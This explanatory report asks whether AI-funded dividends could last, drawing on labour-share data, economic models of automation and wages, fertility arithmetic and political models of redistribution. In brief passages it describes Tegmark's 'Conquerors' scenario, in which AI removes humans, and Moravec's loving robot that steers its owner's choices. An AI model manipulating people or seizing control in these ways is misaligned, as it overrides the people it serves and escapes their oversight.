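# Whether Shared Gains from AI Can Last: Transfers, Political Power and Human Reproduction

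## What the question is and the terms it needs

Most adults today live on what they or their relatives earn by working. If machines powered by artificial intelligence (AI) came to do most paid work more cheaply than people, those adults would need another source of income. The usual proposal is a transfer, which means income or goods that a person receives without working for them, such as a basic income, a pension or a dividend from a public fund. This report asks whether a society that started such transfers could keep them going for generations, a question that draws on economics, political theory, history and demography. Here, a lasting distribution means an arrangement that keeps giving people a share of machine output over many generations.

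In an invented country of ten million people, a public fund owns the automated farms, factories and data centres. These yield $400 billion a year, and the fund pays every resident an equal dividend of $40,000. Rosa was a bookkeeper until software took over her work, and now she and her husband live on their two dividends. They have two children. Their daughter Ines never holds a paid job and has one son, Marc. By the time Marc grows up, the country has reached full automation, meaning machines can do every economically valuable task at lower cost than people, so no employer has a reason to hire him. The dividend pays for all his food, clothing and housing.

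The people who control the machines may stop paying. When the fund began, Rosa's generation still did some of the work and could strike, so the owners gained something by promising dividends, but Marc has no labor to withhold. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a promise is hard to believe when the promiser will later gain by breaking it. Marc might go hungry, or he might live comfortably with no say over whether the comfort continues. Either way he suffers disempowerment, the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It is absolute if he cannot meet his basic needs and relative if he stays well off. Writers on AI call it gradual disempowerment when it happens in small steps, without a single seizure of power.

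Suppose instead that the owners keep their word and the number of claimants grows. A claimant is anyone entitled to a share of the pool: a person already alive, a newborn or, if the law allows, a digital mind. Each claimant's dividend is the pool divided by the number of claimants, so it grows at roughly the growth rate of the pool minus that of the claimants. If the pool grows by 1% a year and the number of claimants by 2%, then after sixty years the pool is 82% larger, the number of claimants has more than tripled, and the dividend has dropped from $40,000 to about $22,000. Dilution is this fall in the dividend when the number of claimants grows faster than the pool. Births alone cause it slowly, but digital minds could cause it in an afternoon, since ten million copies of one program, each with a legal claim, would halve everybody's dividend.

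Alternatively, the owners pay the dividend, the list of recipients stays short, and Marc has no children. Nobody has wronged him. He receives the dividend every year until he dies, and his household ends with his death.

Dilution lowers each person's dividend, while childlessness raises it. If the pool holds steady while each generation is a third smaller than the last, the $40,000 dividend becomes $60,000 and then $90,000. In present-day economies, a shortage of births strains public finances because fewer workers have to support more pensioners. A fund financed by machine output would avoid that strain, and its accounts would look better every year as the population shrank. Dilution and childlessness can also happen together, if digital claimants multiply while human ones dwindle.

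### How income reaches people now

Marc's situation is far from the present one. People now receive income as wages and benefits for work, returns on capital (profits, interest, rent), and transfers. The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for work. Scheid (2026), writing for the financial data company S&P Global, reported that about 54 cents of each dollar of American output went to workers and the rest to business owners as profits, interest or rent. Transfers do not appear in that split because governments mostly pay them by taxing or borrowing income that production has already generated.

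International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives the lowest recent figure. It reported in December that US employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Gross domestic income adds up everyone's earnings from production and should in theory equal gross domestic product, about $33 trillion. According to the article, 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of income.

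That claim needs a small correction, because the share was also below half in 1929, at 49.5%. So 2026 would be the second year below half on record, and the first since 1929. The claim rests on an annual series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US agency that compiles the national accounts, which the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service, FRED, reproduces as *Shares of gross domestic income*. The share rose to 58.4% in 1970, then fell, with several partial recoveries, to 53.3% in 2019. In the version FRED posted in September 2026, it is 50.9% for 2025.

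The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports a higher labour share for the same quarter, 53.0%, which is the lowest since that series began in 1947. The two official figures differ mostly because the agencies count different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics covers only nonfarm businesses, about 76% of the economy, and assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. The Bureau of Economic Analysis covers the whole economy, including government, but counts only employees' pay as labour income, so a self-employed plumber's earnings are part of total income but not labour income.

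Neither number is reliable to a tenth of a point. In August GDN Online reported the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate for the second quarter as 52.9%, and in September the agency put it at 52.8%. In November the agency called the third quarter's 53.0% the lowest in the series, which can only be true if revisions had raised the second-quarter figure by about two tenths of a point or more. Changes this small carry little information, but the long decline is informative. According to Scheid, the same measure averaged 62.4% in the 1980s.

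A falling labour share need not mean lower pay, as International Business Times points out, only that other incomes are growing faster. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly compensation rose 1.0% after inflation while output per hour rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Profits did better. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows that they rose by $206.0 billion in the quarter, after a rise of $384.0 billion in the previous one. Some of that also reaches workers through pension funds and shareholdings, but the labour share does not count it.

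Scheid attributes this decline partly to AI. GDN Online attributes it to weaker unions, the move of factory jobs overseas and automation, and lists AI only as a possible further cause. The timing fits GDN Online's account better. The share of gross domestic income fell by 7.5 points between 1970 and 2025, and about two thirds of that fall had happened by 2019, before the current generation of AI systems existed. AI may well account for some of the remainder, but an aggregate ratio cannot separate its effect from those of the other causes.

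AI systems in late 2026 can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Yet hours worked in US nonfarm businesses were 0.2% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The labour share is near one half, so the economy still needs a vast amount of human work. People can withhold that work, which gives them a kind of protection that Marc lacks. Present conditions are therefore weak evidence about how owners would treat claimants under full automation.

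### Counting births

The childless ending needs different measures. Family lines often end even in populations that are holding steady or growing, so the objection is about averages, not single households. The standard measure is the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have on average if she lived through today's birth rates at each age. To calculate it, statisticians divide the year's births to women of each age by the number of women of that age, then add up the results. If 7 in every 100 women gave birth each year at every age from 20 to 39, and nobody did at other ages, the rate would be 20 × 0.07, or 1.4.

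The rate can mislead because it is based on births in a single year, while women have children over many years. When many women put off having children, the rate drops for some years, even if they eventually have as many as their mothers did. Such a delay may explain a low rate that lasts a year or two, but it can't easily explain one that lasts for decades.

Replacement level is the total fertility rate at which a population neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, about 2.1 in rich countries. It exceeds 2 because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before the end of their childbearing years. Leaving migration aside, dividing the actual rate by 2.1 gives a fair estimate of each generation's size relative to its parents'. At a rate of 1.4 the ratio is two thirds, which is why the dividend rose from $60,000 to $90,000.

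Many rich countries are now well below replacement, but extinction through low birth rates would take many centuries. If every generation were two thirds the size of the last, eight billion people would become about 140 million after ten generations, or roughly three centuries, and about 2.4 million after twenty. Societies would have time to respond to such a slow decline, whereas a payer could stop payments in a week. Anyone forecasting extinction this way also has to assume that birth rates will stay low for centuries in every part of humanity, which is a far stronger claim than that births are low now.

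Population momentum makes the process harder to see. It is the tendency of a population to keep growing or shrinking after birth rates change, because of how many people are already at each age. For example, suppose a population has 300 people under thirty, 200 between thirty and sixty, and 100 over sixty, and that everyone has children at thirty and lives to ninety. If fertility falls to replacement today, the 300 young people will have 300 children, who will later have 300 of their own. The total will rise from 600 to 800 after thirty years and to 900 after sixty, where it will stay, even though each couple only replaces itself.

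If fertility instead falls to two thirds of replacement, the total still rises at first, to 700. After sixty years and two generations of below-replacement births, it is about 630, still above its starting size. It then drops to about 420 after ninety years. Momentum also works against a recovery. A population with 100 young, 200 middle-aged and 300 old people would halve, from 600 to 300, even if fertility returned to replacement immediately.

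### Replacement without killing

The idea that machines could succeed humanity peacefully is decades older than today's AI systems. Hans Moravec, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist and author of *Mind Children*, described it in a 1995 *Wired* interview with Charles Platt, which is in Elon University's database of technology predictions. Moravec expected that by 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people. He expected this to happen without a war, as people bought a housecleaning robot, then upgraded to one that learns, then to one that claims to be conscious and seems to understand its owner, and finally to one that adds intelligence to that personality. People could refuse at each step, but Moravec thought they would want to accept.

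Platt objected that the machines would eventually break free and cause humanity's demise. Moravec rejected the word "demise", saying that robots would be "a continuation of us" and that their arrival would no more be an extinction than the arrival of a new generation of children is.

Comparing robots to children leaves out a step. Children can succeed their parents without ending the species because they are human and can have human children. For robots to take the children's place, people must also stop having children, and it is not obvious that a market in household robots would cause that. It is also unclear how free the choice would be. Moravec's most advanced robot explains to its owner, out of love, why the owner should not do something they want to do. If someone decided against having children after years of such advice, it would be hard to call the decision simply voluntary.

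Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the idea in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the book's twelve futures. In "Descendants", AIs replace humans but give them a "graceful exit", and people come to see the AIs much as proud parents see a child cleverer than themselves. In "Conquerors", AI takes control and gets rid of humans because it sees them as a threat or a waste of resources. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, and they lament their fate. In "Egalitarian Utopia", which comes closest to a lasting distribution, humans live peacefully alongside cyborgs and uploads (minds copied into computers), without property and with a guaranteed income.

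The reproduction objection is that one of these futures could turn into another. Material provision may keep people comfortable, but they may still have too few children for humanity to continue. On this view, a society could build the egalitarian utopia, run it honestly, and still arrive at the graceful exit without anyone having chosen it.

Arguments about AI and human survival often conflate the reproduction objection with two other claims. The first is that AI systems, or people using them, will kill everyone, as in "Conquerors". That depends on what the systems aim at and whether anyone can control them, not on birth rates. The second is that people will survive but be poor, because owners stop paying or because dilution shrinks every share. That depends on political institutions and on how fast the pool and the number of claimants grow, and a secure and generous dividend would refute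 it. Such a dividend would not refute the reproduction objection, which already assumes that the dividend is secure and concerns what people do next.

Different causes of falling births are easy to confuse. If a government lets the dividend sink until couples cannot afford a child, births fall because of deprivation. If it forbids or punishes childbearing, the cause is coercion, and "Zookeeper" points out that people can have food and shelter and still live under someone else's power. In its pure form, the reproduction objection assumes that people are safe, well provided for and free to have children, but have fewer than about two on average. Someone could reply that an arrangement has not failed if it paid everyone who ever lived under it. Whether that reply works depends on whether a voluntary decline would be a loss.

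## Economic models of what there is to share

Every version of Marc's story assumes that the fund takes in $400 billion a year. Whether a real economy near full automation could support such a fund depends on how much it would produce, how much of that would go to wages, and who would receive the rest. Economists broadly agree on the direction of the first two. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the models and finds that fully automating production would sharply raise growth and lower the labour share. Economists agree much less about wage levels. Depending on the assumptions, wages rise for ever, level off, or fall below subsistence, and any of these can happen while total output grows rapidly.

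### Why wages rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, set out the mechanism most fully. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. Their model splits work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs for each. At any time, machines can do every task below some point in the ranking, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement each other, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. For example, a restaurant with a hundred robot cooks and one human waiter can serve only as many tables as the waiter can reach.

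When machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the tasks that still need them. More of the scarce human work gets done, output rises, and the owners of plentiful machines bid up the wages of scarce workers. But the move also crowds people into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down, and this crowding gets more severe as automation spreads. Raising the automated share of tasks from 10% to 20% increases the number of workers per remaining task by an eighth, while raising it from 80% to 90% doubles the number. Eventually each remaining task has as many workers as each automated task has machines. People are then no longer scarce, so an extra worker adds only as much output as an extra machine and earns the same.

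In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, machines have ten times the productive capacity of the workforce, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Putting those values into their formula gives the path below, with output and the wage both equal to 1 before any automation.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
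| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this model, wages rise nearly sevenfold, then fall by about 85% as machines take over a few more tasks. At the end, output is eleven times its starting level, the wage is back where it began, and machine owners receive ten elevenths of all income. Wages only rise until machines do 80% of tasks, so wage data up to that point would not reveal the later fall.

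The rising part of this curve fits the historical record. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) attributes 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. It also estimates that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are still on the rising side, so further automation should raise pay. These findings give some reassurance about the next stages of automation, but they are weak evidence about what happens beyond the peak, which no economy has yet passed.

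The table keeps the number of machines fixed. In practice, people save and build more machines, which makes workers scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, that depends on how fast the set of tasks only humans can do shrinks. With their simulation parameters, faster automation raises wage growth as long as the set shrinks by less than 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, investment can't keep up and wages collapse. The parameters are illustrative, and one implies that machines return 50% a year before depreciation once people stop being scarce, so the thresholds are a better guide to how automation and investment affect wages than to when those effects would occur.

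If machines can eventually do everything, no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. When Korinek and Suh simulate full automation over twenty years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the end. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. The starting values, which reproduce a labour share of 66%, imply that the wage ends about 64% below its starting level, while output settles into growth of 18% a year. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of tasks only people can do. Wages collapse in that simulation too, but recover from about the ninth year as investment catches up. All these simulations hold general productivity constant. If automated research made everything more productive, wages would rise again from their new low level.

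### When labour and capital can both be copied

After the collapse, a worker earns the same as a machine, which could still be a decent wage. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) studies worker-replacing progress, in which machine labour is a perfect substitute for human labour. In the short run, an extra unit of machine labour lowers human wages. The owners of factories and tools gain exactly what existing workers lose, because labour has become more plentiful and equipment relatively scarcer. Investors later build more equipment. If they can do so without delay, each worker ends up with as much equipment as before and the wage returns to its old level. Human labour's share of income still goes to zero, because humans make up an ever smaller part of the workforce.

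This result fails if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, minerals or the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun. A standard textbook formula gives a sense of the size of the problem. With invented exponents, let

output = technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1.

In a competitive economy, the exponents are also the shares of income that go to labour, equipment and land. If labour (human and machine) and equipment each multiply a thousandfold while land stays the same, output rises only about 500-fold, so output per worker and the wage both halve. Landowners' rent rises about 500-fold. Technology would have to become twice as productive to restore the original wage.

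Korinek and Suh show that an input in fixed supply can stop wages from rising even in optimistic scenarios. In one such scenario, people always keep some tasks that machines can't do, and wages rise forever. When they add a fixed input that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, and workers are no longer scarce after about 25 years. The fixed input lowers the return on each additional machine, so savers stop building machines before there are enough to keep workers scarce.

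Korinek and Stiglitz nonetheless conclude that the state can compensate workers by taxing land rent. The tax wouldn't discourage production, because land doesn't shrink or move abroad when a government taxes it. In the example above, human wages fall from 60 to 30 while rents rise from 10 to about 5,000, so a tax of about 0.6% of the rent would cover the loss.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are less hopeful about this remedy. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they point out that a land tax can't raise more than land earns. Natural resources now earn only about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel expect that share to stay low for a long time, though it would presumably reach 100% once solar panels and robot factories filled the world. The two positions are compatible because wages could fall for different reasons. If scarce land pushes wages down,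 rents are large, and taxing them can make up for the lost wages. If wages fall because machines have taken over the last tasks, most of the income goes to the owners of machines, and land taxes collect little of it.

Taxing those owners is harder. Machines wear out within a decade or two, so an investor can move capital abroad by building the replacements there. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor reinvests everything in the other country, the holdings there double in about a decade at a 5% return and in a year at a 100% return.

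### Whether pay could fall below the cost of living

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist, expects wages to hold up better. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy and food production may be bottleneck work, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. As compute (computing capacity) becomes abundant, machines take on all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work. The cost of compute caps wages in both kinds of work. If replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes $5 of compute, no employer will pay an accountant more than $5 an hour. The accountant still has a job because using a person frees that $5 of compute for something else.

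Restrepo argues that under these conditions total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If they did, some workers could move to a zone without AGI, organise production there as they used to, and earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, any rearrangement that raised output would already have happened, so wages outside the zone must be at least as high as the old ones.

This guarantee is limited because Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute at all. Korinek and Suh start from one in which machines already make workers more valuable, and their workers can lose that premium. Restrepo also concedes that the argument fails if production needs other finite resources, because the people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Restrepo adds that wages and land rents combined would still rise, but that would not help a worker who owns no land.

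Restrepo is as pessimistic as anyone about the labour share. If a worker's pay equals the value of the compute that would replace them, labour's share of income can't exceed humanity's share of all computing power. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs at least 10^16 operations a second, that the world's computers could recently manage about 10^21 together, and that they might one day reach 10^54. Eight billion brains would then provide less than one part in 10^26 of all computing power. But the computing power of machines would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match those brains, so labour's share could stay substantial for a good while. The comparison is rough, since software may do a job with far less computing than a brain uses.

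In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI in January 2025, Matthew Barnett argues that wages would depend on finite resources. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. In an economy of humans only, wages can't stay below the cost of food for long, because workers starve, labour becomes scarcer and pay recovers. For machine workers, the minimum is the cost of the energy that runs them. If an AI system gets more work out of each unit of energy than a human body does, competition can push pay below the price of a person's food. That price may rise at the same time, because farmland becomes more valuable as a site for computers.

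Barnett's short-run and long-run odds rest on different arguments. Over the next couple of decades, the danger to wages is that AI workers multiply much faster than the railways, factories and roads they need. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US rail network would be a huge undertaking. But Barnett thinks innovation could plausibly more than offset this problem and raise wages for many years. The long-run argument is that innovation must eventually slow, because productivity growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument is persuasive about the very distant future but implies almost nothing about this century. The odds are therefore Barnett's judgement, informed by the models but not calculated from them.

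A common reply is correct that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning that they give up less than a machine would by doing it, but this doesn't guarantee any minimum level of pay. Suppose a machine works a thousand times faster than a person at surgery and a hundred times faster at sweeping. The person's comparative advantage is in sweeping. If the machine costs $10 an hour to run, nobody will pay the person more than ten cents an hour to sweep. Both sides gain from the trade, even though the sweeper earns too little to buy lunch.

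Barnett's forecast is about wages, not welfare, so people whose work is worth less than their food could still live well on dividends, government support or charity, as Marc does. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, start from the same threshold. They call labour economically redundant when the machine that replaces a person costs less than the person's subsistence. They ask how a planner maximising total well-being would divide work and income. As machines produce more and human work becomes worth less, the planner phases out work, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. Society loses little output when these people stop, and they gain the most from free time. Many current welfare systems instead push the least productive people to work.

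The planner would let people who value the structure or meaning of a job keep doing it, even at a wage of zero. But the scheme assumes that income from machines reaches people before they lose their wages. In the same model, a person with low productivity and too little other income dies.

### Who receives the rest

If labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, nearly all income goes to the owners of machines and scarce resources. Trammell and Patel argue that this would remove something that has long limited inequality. An extra hammer is of little use without another worker to swing it, so as rich people accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and wages rise. Robots that need no workers stay useful however many there are. Their owners can keep reinvesting without driving down their own returns, and whoever saves most gets steadily richer relative to everyone else.

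Wealth is already far more unequal than income. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net worth, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The richest 1% hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. If returns on capital became the only income, most families would start with almost no income. Poor countries would have the same difficulty. They have caught up with rich ones by importing equipment for an underused workforce, and full automation would make that workforce unnecessary.

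Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, questions whether the labour share must vanish. It vanishes only if capital grows without limit, which requires the return on capital to always exceed depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting. Korinek and Suh's numbers easily meet this condition, with a return of 50% against depreciation of 10% and a required return of 4%. When they add a fixed input, the return falls until further saving is no longer worthwhile, and labour keeps a small positive share. Albrecht is therefore right that the result is conditional, but the fixed input that preserves labour's share also lowers the wage.

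A more popular objection is that people will still pay for other people. Some listeners, for example, want a human violinist even if a robot can play perfectly. Trammell examined this in a follow-up essay, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), using a formula in which machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most one. The labour share can still approach 100%, because once people have all the machine-made goods they want, they spend the rest of their money on what remains scarce. With one unit of human-made goods, the labour share is 9% when there is one unit of machine-made goods, 52% when there are five, and 99% when there are ten.

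Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall. Human performance would compete with other scarce things, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, and with goods people buy to outdo each other, such as weapons and legal services. It would also compete for time. A rich audience with excellent machine-made entertainment may not go to a human concert even if it is free, much as few people would commute on a free horse. In the United States today, mining is 1.2% of gross domestic product, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are under 0.6%. Trammell describes these as arguments of varying rigour, and they don't settle the question. The question matters less for Marc, because a high labour share earned by a few star performers would leave everyone else as dependent on transfers as before.

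Other critics question whether the owners would be human. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel take for granted that people will still hold the capital and that property claims will last indefinitely. A reader commenting beneath the essay goes further and predicts that new forms of capital will appear so quickly, and AI systems will understand them so much better than people do, that the human share of ownership will drop to roughly zero. These objections are about whether a legal claim on an automated economy's output would still be worth anything, not how much that economy could produce.

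### Output multiplied by the labour share

Labour income is output multiplied by the labour share, so fast enough growth can make up for a falling share. The economist Alex Tabarrok worked through the consequences in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, a September 2026 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He assumes that without AI, output per person grows by 2% a year and workers receive 60% of output.

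Suppose AI cuts that share to 30% in ten years. Without AI, output would grow from 100 to about 122, and workers would receive 73. For a 30% share to equal 73, output must reach about 244, twice the no-AI level. Annual growth must therefore be 1.02 × 2^(1/10) − 1, or about 9.3%. Growth of 5% would let the share fall to 45% without loss to workers, and growth of 10% would let it fall to 28%.

Where growth falls short, transfers have to fill the gap. In Tabarrok's most dramatic scenario, with growth of 10% and a labour share of 22.9%, the gap is only 5.3% of output. US federal payroll taxes raise about 6% of output, so replacing them with a tax that also falls on spending from wealth could cover much of the gap.

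How reassuring this calculation is depends on the growth rate it assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports a survey in which economists and AI experts expected annual growth of about 3.5% even if AI progressed extremely rapidly. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* puts common estimates of AI's effect at roughly 1.5 percentage points a year, which also implies growth of about 3.5%. If the labour share fell to 30%, the gap would be about 22% of output at that growth rate, or 30% if growth stayed at 2%. Pay is already lagging slightly behind output. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that real pay was flat or slightly down in the second quarter, while output grew by 1.7%.

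Growth also stops helping workers as their share of output approaches zero. At a share of 3%, output must be twenty times its no-AI level for workers to earn as much as they would without AI, which takes growth of about 38% a year for ten years. Near full automation, growth and the labour share are linked, though Tabarrok treats them as separate numbers. In Korinek and Suh's model of a fully automated economy, output grows by 18% a year but the wage doesn't grow at all, because the labour share falls as fast as output rises.

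Total labour income can also hide large losses, as Tabarrok acknowledges. If the best-paid tenth of workers went from earning 30% of all labour income to earning 65%, the total could stay the same while average pay for everyone else halved. A calculation based on the total would then imply that nobody needed compensation. Similarly, when Korinek and Suh give workers different skills in their model, a shrinking group of stars earns ever more, and automation devalues most other people's work.

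The dividend's value also depends on prices. Suppose Marc spends $12,000 of his $40,000 on housing and the rest on other things. If automation halves the price of everything else but competition for land triples rents, the same purchases would cost him $50,000. Korinek and Stiglitz expect something like this in cities, where wealthy owners would take the best locations and push workers to the edges. Energy could also become more expensive if data centres bid for it. A fund that owned machines but no land or power supply would then have the wrong assets, because it would have to cover higher rents and energy prices without receiving any of the income from them.

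Even so, the sums needed look affordable in a fast-growing economy. If wages vanished and output per person grew by 10% a year instead of 2%, transfers that replaced all the labour income people would have had without AI would take 28% of output after ten years, 13% after twenty and 6% after thirty, provided that the number of claimants didn't grow and land didn't become a tight constraint. The models therefore show that there could be enough to share, but not that anyone would share it. Korinek and Juelfs assume a benevolent planner, Korinek and Stiglitz set the politics aside as a separate and perhaps harder question, and Tabarrok calculates the size of a transfer without asking who would agree to it. Whether owners would give up even 6% depends on what they would gain or lose by refusing.

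## Political models of why the payments would continue or stop

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and a small group owns the machines. Everyone else could revolt. A successful revolt would win them 60 units, because the fighting would destroy the other 40, and revolting costs them 5 whether or not they win. If their chance of success is 50%, a revolt is worth 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 25 to them, so the owners must pay them 25 to prevent a revolt. The owners would rather pay that than take an even chance of losing everything. If the chance of success is 1%, a revolt is worth 0.6 − 5 = −4.4, so the owners need not pay anything. The payment reaches zero when the chance of success falls to about 8%.

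In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) used this kind of reasoning to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them. In their model a revolt always succeeds, but how much wealth survives it is uncertain. In most years nothing would survive, so nobody revolts. In a few years, perhaps after a lost war or during a slump, enough would survive to make a revolt worthwhile, and the elite has to respond.

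Full automation would make strikes and protests less likely to succeed. A strike would achieve nothing if nobody needed the strikers' work. Automated forces would obey whoever controlled them, removing the chance that soldiers or police refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that AI surveillance might let a state predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on the government.

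Owners may also be protected because people get used to having less. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, models revolt as something people join only after a sharp fall in their living standards, and only until they adapt to it. The opportunity for revolt lasts roughly (1/γ) × ln(Δ/ε) years, where γ is the speed at which people adapt, Δ is the size of the fall and ε is the smallest fall that would move them to act. If half of the shock wears off every two years and the fall is 7.5 times that minimum, the opportunity lasts just under six years. Ova's estimates range from four to nine. By the same logic, owners who reduced a dividend slowly might never provoke a revolt. A cut of 2% a year would halve Marc's $40,000 in about 35 years without a sharp fall in any single year.

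Ova also argues that people who get their news from personalised feeds find it harder to revolt, because each may be angry without knowing that the others are too. In this model, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's, the elite redistributes exactly as much as the threat of revolt requires.

The figures Ova gives for present-day transfers fit that claim poorly. In 2019 the United States, Britain and Finland had nearly the same inequality of market incomes, with Gini coefficients of 0.505, 0.508 and 0.512. (A Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it.) After taxes and transfers, the coefficients were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. It seems unlikely that Finns were so much closer to revolt than Americans, so other factors, such as voting systems, unions or beliefs about fairness, must explain much of the difference. Some of these factors might sustain transfers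 even after the threat of revolt is gone.

### Promises that outlast the threat

The commitment problem arises when the threat of revolt comes and goes. Suppose the figures in the example are yearly amounts, so that a revolt is worth 25 a year forever, and the owners can hand over at most 50 in any year. If revolt is possible in only one year in ten, the owners will pay only in those years. The poor can then expect a long-run average of at most 5 a year, so they will revolt while they can. A promise of 25 every year would not stop them, even if it were sincere, because everyone knows the owners would gain by not paying in calm years. If revolt is possible in eight years out of ten, the average payment can be as high as 40, and the owners can prevent revolt without giving up power.

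Acemoglu and Robinson argue that giving the poor majority the vote lets redistribution continue after the threat of revolution has passed, because the majority can then set taxes in calm years too. On this account, a well-organised working class is less likely to win the vote, because its threat is permanent and that makes the elite's promises to it believable. They think this explains why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got Bismarck's welfare state before it got real democracy, while Britain and France extended the franchise. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, he told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." British taxes later rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927.

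Another explanation for democratisation is that elites came to believe in equality. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that Rousseau and Paine had readers all over Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden democratised only around the end of the First World War, amid severe unrest. They accept that changed attitudes mostly explain why British women got the vote, but point out that women's suffrage did little to redistribute income from rich to poor. For Marc, this is a significant concession because it suggests that beliefs can be enough when the powerful lose little by acting on them.

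The historical evidence for the threat account is suggestive but not decisive. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany preceded reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. But the University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* points to research showing that states lacked the administrative capacity for redistributive taxation before they extended the vote. If so, elites could not have bought peace with temporary transfers in the way the model assumes. A ruling group may even avoid building a tax system that others could later use against it. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) also comments on a correction Acemoglu and Robinson had to make to the proposition that states their main result. The general argument about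 passing threats is therefore more dependable than the model's exact conditions for reform.

Rosa's generation was in the position of the nineteenth-century poor. Its power to strike was fading, so a one-year payment would have been worth little. It needed an arrangement that would still bind the owners in Marc's time. A democracy already has the vote, so the question is whether the vote would continue to bind the owners.

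The 1832-style model assumes that nobody can take the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), drop that assumption and let the rich mount a coup, which destroys some income for a while but ends redistribution. The poor would like to prevent this by promising low taxes, but, like the rich, they cannot commit to keeping their promises. In a more unequal society, the majority wants higher taxes, so the rich gain more from a coup. Argentina introduced universal male suffrage in 1912, lost democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and regained it in 1946, 1973 and 1983.

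An automated economy whose machines belonged to a few people would be an extreme case of such inequality, and it might also make a coup easier. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the hard part of a coup today is persuading commanders and soldiers to go along. With a robot army, a few people with administrator access might be enough.

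Acemoglu and Robinson suggest spreading the ownership of assets, for instance through land reform, so that the majority later has less reason to tax the rich heavily. A public fund that owned the machines would work the same way. But the owners can foresee the reform, and their best chance to resist is before it is complete. Acemoglu and Robinson give Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as examples.

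Voters could also lose power while elections continued. *How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to fears of an AI oligarchy by pointing out that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. These powers protect voters as long as they form their own views. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites that need majority approval and can pay to shift what the majority wants. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, a single elite moves opinion faster, and often towards division, because a nearly even split is cheap to tip either way later. When two elites compete, cheaper persuasion can either increase or reduce division. If changing the majority's mind cost owners less than the dividend, they could end the payments without a coup.

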